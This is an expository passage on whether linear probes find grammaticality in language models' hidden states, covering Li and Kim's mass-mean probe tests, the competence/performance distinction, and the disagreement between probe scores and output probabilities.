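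*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, by Jane Li and Najoung Kim (July 2026), reports broader tests of the simpler mass-mean probe, a single direction between two class averages. Li and Kim used 25 models and nearly 400 sets of sentences in six languages, plus 26 sets about other properties, such as truth and plausibility. When they fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, it beat versions fitted to shuffled labels by at least five points on 13 percent of BLiMP's sets in the smallest model and 94 percent in the largest.

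Li and Kim's more direct test checked whether the probes had confused grammaticality with probability. They fitted probes to the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would learn to label improbable sentences as grammatical, and should do worse than chance on ordinary sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Implausible sentences lowered accuracy by about one point on average. Li and Kim also removed from the probe's direction whatever it shared with directions for truth, plausibility and similar properties, which made almost no difference. To check this method, they removed what the direction shared with other grammaticality probes, and accuracy dropped to chance.

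On BLiMP pairs, Li and Kim's probe did up to 13.4 points worse than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. They conclude that some grammatical information in the hidden states doesn't reach the output, so probabilities may understate what a model distinguishes.

That is plausible, but a probe that outperforms the model's probabilities doesn't prove it. The probe learns from thousands of labelled sentences which differences count, while the model isn't trained to make its probabilities reflect grammar alone. Neither study alters the hidden states to see whether the model's preferences change, so neither shows that the model uses the signal. Li and Kim say that the connection between their grammaticality direction and syntactic structure has not yet been established. A model could have a direction that distinguishes faulty sentences from good ones without building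 anything like a dependency tree.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in speech. Linguists use this distinction to explain mismatches between what people know and what they do. Someone who says "The key to the cabinets are on the table" usually knows that the verb should agree with "key" and has made a slip.

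In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues apply the distinction between competence and performance to models, treating probe scores as a measure of competence and written answers to instructions as performance. On the BLiMP tasks with both kinds of result, the two rankings of models were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Waldis and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer probes, because answering a question about a sentence also requires following instructions. Most of the prompted results were below chance, which supports them on that point. But their finding is about prompting. Agarwal and colleagues found a mismatch using probabilities, which require no instructions, and drew the opposite conclusion. They recommended tests like BLiMP as the gold standard for syntactic competence.

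The mismatch between probe scores and behaviour doesn't establish whether hidden states or output probabilities are the right standard for competence. Competence is supposed to help explain performance, so a direction in the hidden states that has no effect on any word the model predicts doesn't count as competence merely because it is internal. Probabilities aren't a pure measure of competence either, because a model that predicts text well has to give common errors a fair amount of probability, even if it distinguishes them perfectly from the correct forms.

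Agarwal and colleagues go further and suggest that their negative result makes it unnecessary to ask whether models use what probes find, but this doesn't follow. Two models could both choose verbs by following the link to the subject, with one storing the link in a form that suits the structural probe and the other in a partly non-linear form. The probe would score them differently, although they use the same information and make the same choices. Across many such models, probe scores and accuracy could be unrelated even though every model uses the link. Scores and accuracy could also be correlated without any model using what the probe finds, for example if larger models do better on both.

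Cases where the measures disagree are therefore worth studying individually. Suppose a grammaticality probe rejects a sentence to which the model assigns a higher probability than to its grammatical partner. The sentence may express a likelier message, the probe may be wrong, or the model may represent the distinction without using it. Rewriting the pair so that the messages match more closely would test the first explanation. An experimenter could test the third by strengthening the grammaticality signal in the hidden states and checking whether the grammatical sentence becomes the more probable one, while the relative probabilities of plausible and implausible sentences stay the same.
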